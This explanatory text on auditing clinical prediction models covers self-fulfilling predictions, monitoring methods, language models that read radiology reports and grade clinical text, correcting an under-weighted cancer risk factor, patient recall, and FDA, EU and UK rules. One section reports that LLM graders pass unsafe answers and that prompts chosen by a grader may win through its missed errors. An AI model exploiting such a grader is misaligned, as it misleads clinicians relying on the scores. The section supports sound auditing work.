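A model in use can distort its own statistics by prompting treatment that prevents the predicted event, much as intensive care hid the danger of asthma in the pneumonia data. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of an unplanned return to hospital within a month. Clinicians arrange an early follow-up appointment for 800 of them, which halves their risk. Only 180 patients return instead of 300, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.60 and an accurate model appears to overestimate risk. If the developer retrained the model on these records, it would predict lower risks for such patients, who might then lose their appointments.

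A harmful model can look accurate for a similar reason. Suppose a model gives a group of frail patients a 60% risk of dying, although only 30% would die with full treatment. Because of this prediction, doctors don't offer them intensive care, and 60% die. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 1.00, so the hospital's statistics show perfect calibration. Researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test for whether a model's predictions change outcomes, including a version for monitoring.

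Feng and colleagues compare three ways to correct the statistics, using a model that predicts hospital readmission. One is to assign the treatment, here an early appointment, at random with known probabilities. Suppose each of the 1,000 patients has a 20% chance of going without an early appointment, and 60 of the 200 patients without one return to hospital. Weighting these returns as in the random scans of low-scoring patients gives an estimated 60/0.2 = 300 returns if nobody in the group had an early appointment, which matches the prediction. However, chance then decides part of some patients' care, which would be unacceptable for a treatment known to save lives.

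The hospital can instead let clinicians decide, and estimate each patient's probability of treatment from the records. Monitoring can't begin until the hospital has spent an initial period learning how clinicians respond to the model. This method also assumes that the records contain every factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and that similar patients sometimes get different treatment. Clinicians may follow a better model more closely, which would make the second assumption less likely to hold.

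The third method works with models that predict a patient's risk both with and without the treatment. The hospital takes the prediction for the treatment each patient actually received and looks for groups in which these predictions are too extreme. A prediction of 8% when the real risk is 15% counts as too extreme because it is too far from 50%, so the method suits searching for under-weighted risk factors. It needs no weights or initial period, but without randomization it still depends on complete records. The result is harder to interpret than a simple accuracy rate, and an alarm may reflect a fault that was present at launch. Feng and colleagues treat this possibility as a reason for caution, but a hospital looking for under-weighted factors would want to know about such a fault.

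In their simulations, this third method consistently detected a change best among the methods that accounted for treatment. Ignoring treatment sometimes gave the fastest detection and sometimes some of the slowest. Randomizing treatment sped up detection in some scenarios and slowed it in others. The researchers did not simulate violations of the methods' assumptions, so the methods may do worse on real records.

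A hospital can also withhold the model itself at random. In one trial, two sub-units of Bern's intensive care unit alternate between periods with and without BEACON's alerts. Comparing deaths and organ failure between those periods tests whether the alerts help patients, which measures of accuracy can't do. However, patients in the periods without alerts miss any benefit.

Such comparisons also help separate an alert's effects from those of the illness. Doctors in Bern ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves.

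### Language models that collect outcomes and grade answers

Confirmed diagnoses are often recorded in free text, such as radiologists' reports, and few hospitals have staff to read thousands of them. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used nine language models to check a commercial tool that flags brain haemorrhages on head CT scans. The tool had processed 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals and flagged 1,469 of them (4.9%). The language models read the conclusion of each radiologist's report and recorded whether it described a haemorrhage.

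Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mainly those where the tool and the language models disagreed. They set aside 236 (14%) as ambiguous or incomplete. On the remaining 1,490, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o did best, with AUROCs of 0.78, while the smallest model did no better than chance. Llama 3.3 identified 85% of the haemorrhages but also flagged 28% of the reports that described none. These reports were unusually difficult and the language models are now old, so a current model reading ordinary reports should make fewer errors.

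The tool's measured performance depended on which language model was used to interpret the reports. Flanders and colleagues measured the tool's agreement with the reports using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the same scans, the tool scored 0.52 when the reports were interpreted by GPT-4o alone and 0.57 when they were interpreted by a vote of all nine models. The researchers conclude that a vote is more reliable than one model, but the higher score shows only that the vote agreed more often with the tool, not that it was more accurate about what the reports said. The radiologists could also see the tool's results when they wrote their reports, which may have raised its score whichever language model was used.

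Voting doesn't remove errors that the models share. The instructions didn't define "intracranial" haemorrhage, and the models often counted bleeding under the scalp, which is outside the skull. Flanders and colleagues also describe a larger study in which Rohren and colleagues used GPT-4o to read reports on 332,809 head scans and found it very accurate. But the manual review covered 200 scans that the haemorrhage tool had flagged, so it can't show how well GPT-4o identifies haemorrhages that the tool missed.

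Even small error rates in recording outcomes can distort an audit when the disease is rare. Suppose that a language model reads the later notes of the department's patients, misses 5% of embolisms and wrongly reports one in 1% of the other patients. Among the 900 patients a month without cancer, it would count 51 embolisms instead of 45. The ratio for this group would appear to be 0.99 instead of 0.87, hiding that the diagnostic model overestimates their risk.

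Hospitals also use language models to grade text that can't be checked against a recorded outcome, such as medical advice or a summary of a visit. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) argues that these graders need auditing too. In one study it cites, eight designs of grader detected added or altered facts well but could barely distinguish a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. A grader may therefore miss that a language model's advice to a breathless patient ignores the patient's cancer. In another study, graders passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. In a third, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

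*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly by Google employees, recommends checking automated graders against human experts and preferably using a grader from a different model family. A different family may help, but Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that models from different families can still share errors.

A grader can agree with doctors on most cases and still be useless. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, a grader that passes every note agrees with the doctors on the other 95. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting missed errors separately and having clinicians review a random sample of the cases the grader passed, without showing them its verdict. If the clinicians find no errors in 300 such cases, the true rate of missed errors among passed cases is probably below 1%. The hospital should also have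 the grader regularly rescore a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled. Because the cases stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the grader rather than the system it grades.

When a hospital uses the grades to choose between prompts, the chosen prompt may have scored highest because the grader missed its errors. Clinicians should therefore compare the new version with the old one on cases that were not used to make the choice.

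### How many hospitals monitor their models

The US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their health records in 2024. Of those, 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% didn't know, although the survey went to the person at each hospital who knew most about its information technology.

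These figures probably overstate how much monitoring takes place. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and ASTP relied on what those hospitals reported. The question covered any evaluation or monitoring after launch, so a hospital that had checked a model once could answer yes. ASTP also did not ask whether hospitals compared predictions with diagnoses in separate groups of patients, which they would need to do to find an under-weighted risk factor.

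Other evidence suggests that many tools are released without a monitoring plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. Saleem and colleagues list weak plans for monitoring drift among the persistent problems in their 23 emergency department studies. Even where the law requires the manufacturer to monitor a tool, the hospital usually holds the diagnoses needed to do so.

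Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute for monitoring. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own, and *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about complaints and later audits. Under-weighting is especially unlikely to cause complaints. A cancer patient sent home without a scan may go to another hospital with a clot two weeks later, and neither the patient nor the doctors there would know that a model had put the risk at 4%.

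## Correcting, withdrawing and reporting a faulty model

Suppose the audit has confirmed that the department's model gives cancer too little weight. Each month about 15 cancer patients have an embolism, and six of them score below 5% and get no scan. A proper repair may take months, so the hospital has to protect these patients before it knows how to fix the model.

### Protecting patients before the repair

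The hospital can warn its doctors within hours, without changing the software, but a warning is weak protection because doctors have to remember it and guess how far to adjust each estimate. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost to a biased model. A notice beside each cancer patient's estimate would probably work better than an email to all staff. A vague warning could also make doctors distrust the model's estimates for everyone else.

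Hiding the estimate for cancer patients is safer. In the invented reader test, doctors scanned 75% of cancer cases on their own but only 47% after seeing a wrong estimate. But hiding it also removes whatever help the model gives doctors in ranking cancer patients. The software will still show estimates for patients whose cancer is missing from the record, so it should prompt the doctor for any cancer diagnosis before showing an estimate.

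Lowering the action threshold is another quick option, but it suits cancer patients better than everyone else. A cancer patient who scores 2.5% has a real risk of about 5%. Suppose that 600 of the 800 low-scoring cancer patients score at least 2.5%, and that 52 of them have an embolism. Scanning all 600 would mean 548 unnecessary scans, or about 11 for each embolism found, well within the 19 that the hospital accepts. Suppose also that 2,500 patients without cancer score between 2.5% and 5%, and that 75 of them have an embolism. Scanning them too would add about 32 unnecessary scans for each embolism found in this group, which is over the hospital's limit. Lowering the threshold only for cancer patients still leaves the wrong risk on the screen, and a doctor who sees "3%" beside an instruction to scan may ignore the instruction.

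The department's best first step is to hide the estimate for cancer patients, tell doctors why, and leave the model running for everyone else. Switching it off completely would make sense if the hospital couldn't tell which patients the fault affects. But it can, and the other 9,000 patients would lose a model whose estimates for them are only slightly too high.

### Why the cause should decide the repair

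Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that a hospital should find out why a model is miscalibrated before adjusting it. They call adjusting it without knowing the cause "reflexive recalibration".

Their main example is a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital A developed the model, and Hospital B finds that the predicted probabilities are wrong for its own patients because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently. Hospital B could recalibrate the model to its patients. But if its pathologists are about to adopt Hospital A's method, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong at Hospital B, where the original would then be accurate. If Hospital B's current method is unusual, the recalibrated model will also do worse than the original in most other hospitals.

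In one real case, the right weight for a risk factor depends on how clinics record it. The developers of PCPTRC, a prostate cancer risk calculator, used data from a screening trial that recorded every participant's family history, including minor cancers in distant relatives. Clinics tend to note a family history only when it is striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a young brother. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in a clinic than in the trial, so the calculator gives it too little weight there. A clinic could raise the weight, but this would exaggerate the risk for many patients if the clinic later started asking everyone about their relatives.

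Swaminathan and colleagues add that knowledge of the cause of a fault can be used at other hospitals, whereas local recalibration must be repeated at each one. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds, too few for a validation study of their own.

Their case has limits. The two-hospital example is hypothetical, and they give no instance of recalibration that harmed real patients. Many of the causes they list are the original researchers' best guesses. They also accept that a hospital may lack the data or expertise to find the cause, and that even a partial understanding is useful. Still, the department's own example shows why the cause matters:

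| Why cancer patients' predictions are too low | Suitable repair | Effect of adding a correction to the cancer code |
|---|---|---|
| The fitting procedure shrank the weight | Add a correction or refit the model | Repairs the fault |
| The records miss many cancers | Take cancer status from a registry or ask the doctor | Misses patients without a code and raises the risk of those with a wrong one |
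| A software update dropped the code | Restore the code | None, because no patient has the code |
| Doctors missed clots in cancer patients in the training data | Correct or refit the model using complete follow-up | Works only if the correction itself comes from complete follow-up |

Recalibration clearly does harm in the third case. The correct one-input model from earlier gives cancer patients a 15% risk and everyone else 5%. When the software drops the cancer code, everyone gets 5%, and the model predicts 500 embolisms when there are 600. Raising every prediction to 6% makes the totals match, but 6% is still too low for cancer patients, whose risk is 15%. The adjustment stays in place when someone later restores the code, so the model then gives cancer patients 17.6% and everyone else 6%, which is wrong for all 10,000 patients.

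### Correcting or refitting the probabilities

Suppose the investigation shows that the model's weight for cancer is wrong and the cancer records are accurate. Recalibrating the overall average would change nothing, because the model already predicts 600 embolisms and the department finds 600. Changing the calibration slope wouldn't fix this either, because any correction based on the score alone gives the same new probability to two patients who both scored 4%, even if only one of them has cancer.

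The correction has to use cancer status. The offset regression supplied the two terms, which add 0.71 to the log-odds of cancer patients and subtract 0.15 from everyone else's:

| Patient | Original probability | Corrected probability | Change in care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active cancer | 4% | 7.8% | Now gets a scan |
| Active cancer | 2% | 4.0% | None |
| No cancer | 5.5% | 4.8% | No longer gets a scan |

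The last row shows a new risk. Patients without cancer who scored between 5% and about 5.8% will no longer get a scan, and nearly one in 20 of them has an embolism. The hospital's threshold implies that it accepts this risk, but its doctors should know about the change before it happens.

The correction is also an average, so it can be wrong for part of the group. Suppose the model was already right about cancer patients on chemotherapy but gave far too low a risk for untreated ones. Adding 0.71 to the log-odds would then raise a treated patient's correct 15% to 26%. The auditor should check both groups before using one correction for all cancer patients.

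Missing diagnoses also make the correction too small. If the hospital knew of only 114 of the 150 embolisms among its cancer patients, it would add 0.39 to the log-odds instead of 0.71. A cancer patient who scored 3% would then move to 4.4% and still get no scan, although the real risk is 5.9%.

Refitting means estimating the model's weights again, perhaps with new inputs. It can fix faults that adding one term can't, such as a cancer weight that should vary with age. But it changes everyone's probabilities and can create new errors in small groups, so the hospital has to repeat the whole audit. Records made while the model was in use are also risky training data, because they may list patients with missed clots as healthy. If the developer changes the data, method and inputs together, as the VA did with REACH VET 2.0, nobody can tell which change helped.

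A hospital that bought the model should normally ask the developer to make these changes, because altering the output of a regulated product may make the hospital legally responsible for it as a manufacturer.

### Finding the patients the model misjudged

Repairing the model does nothing for patients who have already gone home. If the hospital stored each prediction with its inputs, it can find them in five steps:

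1. Establish when the fault began and which versions of the software had it. A weight that was always too low goes back to the first day of use.
2. List every cancer patient the model scored in that period, using a cancer registry as well as the hospital's codes.
3. Calculate each patient's corrected probability, and keep those who scored below 5% but should have scored 5% or more.
4. Set aside patients who have since had a scan or a diagnosis, and review any deaths separately.
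5. Have a doctor review the remaining patients and decide whom to contact first.

After ten months of use, the third step leaves 600 patients, 52 of whom had an embolism. Eight of the other 200 low-scoring cancer patients also had one, but a correct model would not have sent them for a scan either. The fault therefore accounts for 52 of the 60 missed embolisms.

Which patients to recall depends on whether acting now can still help them. An untreated lung clot is most dangerous in the first weeks, so the hospital should immediately phone the 60 or so patients from the past month, about five of whom had a clot when they came in. For someone who visited nine months ago and feels well, a scan would reveal little about any clot they had then, would expose them to radiation, and might find something harmless. A letter explaining the error and the symptoms to watch for would be more suitable. Slower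 diseases justify going back further. For example, British practices could usefully review QRISK2 scores from years earlier because those patients could still start taking a statin.

### Testing the repaired model

The repaired model has to pass the same tests as the original, on patients whose data were not used to make the correction. The hospital can start with stored records. In the example, the corrected model gives a probability of at least 5% to 142 of the 150 cancer patients with an embolism (95%), well above the audit plan's minimum of 80%. If the correction was estimated from these same patients, the result overstates the model's performance.

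A new silent trial gives better evidence but takes time. The plan allows an observed-to-expected ratio of up to 1.25 for cancer patients. Even if the true ratio is exactly 1, the trial needs about 66 embolisms among cancer patients before the top of the 95% confidence interval falls below 1.25. That takes about 440 cancer patients, or more than four months in this department, plus three months for the last diagnoses to come in. The hospital should keep hiding the old estimates for cancer patients until then.

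The auditor should also retest the groups that passed before, since a repair can make the model worse for them. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, suggest a local acceptance test and monitoring in which each warning sign leads to an action chosen in advance. They present their templates as concepts and have not validated them. They note that a limited first deployment fits well with planned software changes, so the department could start with one shift or one site.

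When the new version goes live, the hospital has to withdraw the old warning. Otherwise, a doctor who has learned to double the model's estimate for cancer patients would read a correct 7.8% as about 15%. The hospital also has to update the control chart, because the new version predicts about 15 embolisms a month among cancer patients instead of 8.

### US rules on decision software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees diagnostic software only if it counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions software must meet to be excluded from this category. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as symptoms and test results, and must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional review the basis for its advice, so that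 they don't rely mainly on the software.

The department's model probably fails the last condition. The FDA thinks clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time for such a review, and notes that people rely more on automated advice when time is short. Its examples of devices include software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke, and software that checks ECG reports and blood results for signs of a heart attack. A model used during emergency visits to estimate the risk of a lung clot closely resembles the second example.

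FDA guidance is less strict for some software that predicts events further in the future. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for some software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still oversees the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The guidance also exempts some tools that suggest possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and a developer might argue that this exemption covers an embolism model. The guidance describes the FDA's current thinking and is not binding.

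If the model is a device, the developer may need FDA permission before changing it. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how to get that permission in advance. The developer submits a plan, in which it sets out the intended changes, their possible effects, and how it will develop, test and introduce them. Once the FDA authorizes the device with this plan, the developer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. A plan that covered local recalibration could therefore speed up the cancer correction.

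Hospitals are about to lose a source of information about the models they buy. Since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who built it, its known risks, the data behind it and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists the nature of the inputs among the required details. Developers have also had to manage the tools' risks.

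A final rule called HTI-5 removes both requirements. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication, which was scheduled for 28 October, and some parts follow on 1 January 2027. The disclosure rules therefore still applied in early December 2026 but had only weeks left. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes the change as part of an effort to cut compliance costs. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, and should add some that matter more for under-weighting, such as observed and expected cases for each major risk factor.

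Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act separately bars health programs that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The American College of Radiology explains that hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools, and that they had to comply by 1 May 2025. It also reported that the government's enforcement plans had become less clear. In June 2026, after a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, the health department, HHS (2026), announced that the rule's "core protections" remained in effect.

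US disability rules generally treat cancer as a disability, so a model that gives it too little weight could be challenged under Section 1557. It is much less certain that a statistical error of this kind amounts to unlawful discrimination. Most risk factors, such as recent surgery or an earlier clot, are not in themselves protected characteristics, so the Section 1557 rule gives hospitals little reason to test how a model weights them.

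### European and British rules

In the European Union, most diagnostic AI software falls under the Medical Device Regulation. Ardic and Dinc explain that manufacturers must keep monitoring a device after its launch and, where appropriate, collect further clinical evidence. The regulation also requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days after a death. Its definition of an incident includes indirect harm, which matters because a low probability harms a patient only through a doctor's decision.

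The EU AI Act adds duties on risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight for AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. It also requires hospitals to stop using such a system and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. As passed in 2024, the act applied these duties from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. On either date, the duties did not yet apply in December 2026, although the device regulation already did.

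In Great Britain, the MHRA regulates diagnostic software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Stricter rules on monitoring took effect on 16 June 2025 and require manufacturers to report serious incidents within 15 days at most. Hospital staff can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. English hospitals have a legal duty, called the duty of candour, to tell patients about safety incidents that caused significant harm. The MHRA also has a longer program of reform for software and AI, but its proposals impose no duties until they become law.

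### Incident reports and responsibility

US hospitals and manufacturers both have reporting duties, but only for devices. Under the federal Medical Device Reporting regulation, a hospital has 10 working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer about a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. A manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must usually tell the FDA within 10 working days.

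These reporting systems are poorly suited to finding an under-weighted risk factor, because someone first has to connect the harm with the model. In the department, 24 of the 60 cancer patients with missed clots returned and were diagnosed. Each case looked like an ordinary missed embolism, and only the audit showed that the model had underestimated risk for the whole group. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analyzed 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning and found that problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events. Staff can often spot a data problem, such as a poor image, in a single case, but a probability of 4% that should have been 8% looks normal. A hospital that confirms an under-weighted risk factor should therefore report the pattern, including the number of patients, the observed-to-expected ratio and the software version,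 as well as any individual injuries.

The law does not clearly settle who should pay when a model's error harms a patient. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, published a position on this in October 2026. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors, developers and the organizations that deploy AI each have distinct responsibilities. The AMA also argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the framework targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make a hospital or doctor cover the cost of claims against the vendor.

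The AMA has an interest in limiting doctors' liability, and its framework is not law, but its argument fits the department's case. The developer chose the training data and the weight for cancer, the hospital decided whether to audit the model, and the doctor saw only the 4% estimate and three plausible reasons for it. A doctor who ignored a clear warning about cancer patients would have a weaker defence.

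Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, describes an "accountability vacuum" in which nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring or correcting a clinical AI system. Agyei proposes assigning these duties throughout a system's life, along with procedures for investigating incidents, informing patients and offering redress, but notes that the law does not yet impose all of them. A hospital can settle much of this in its contract before the model goes live by specifying who can switch the model off, how quickly the developer must investigate a confirmed fault, and who pays for recalling patients.
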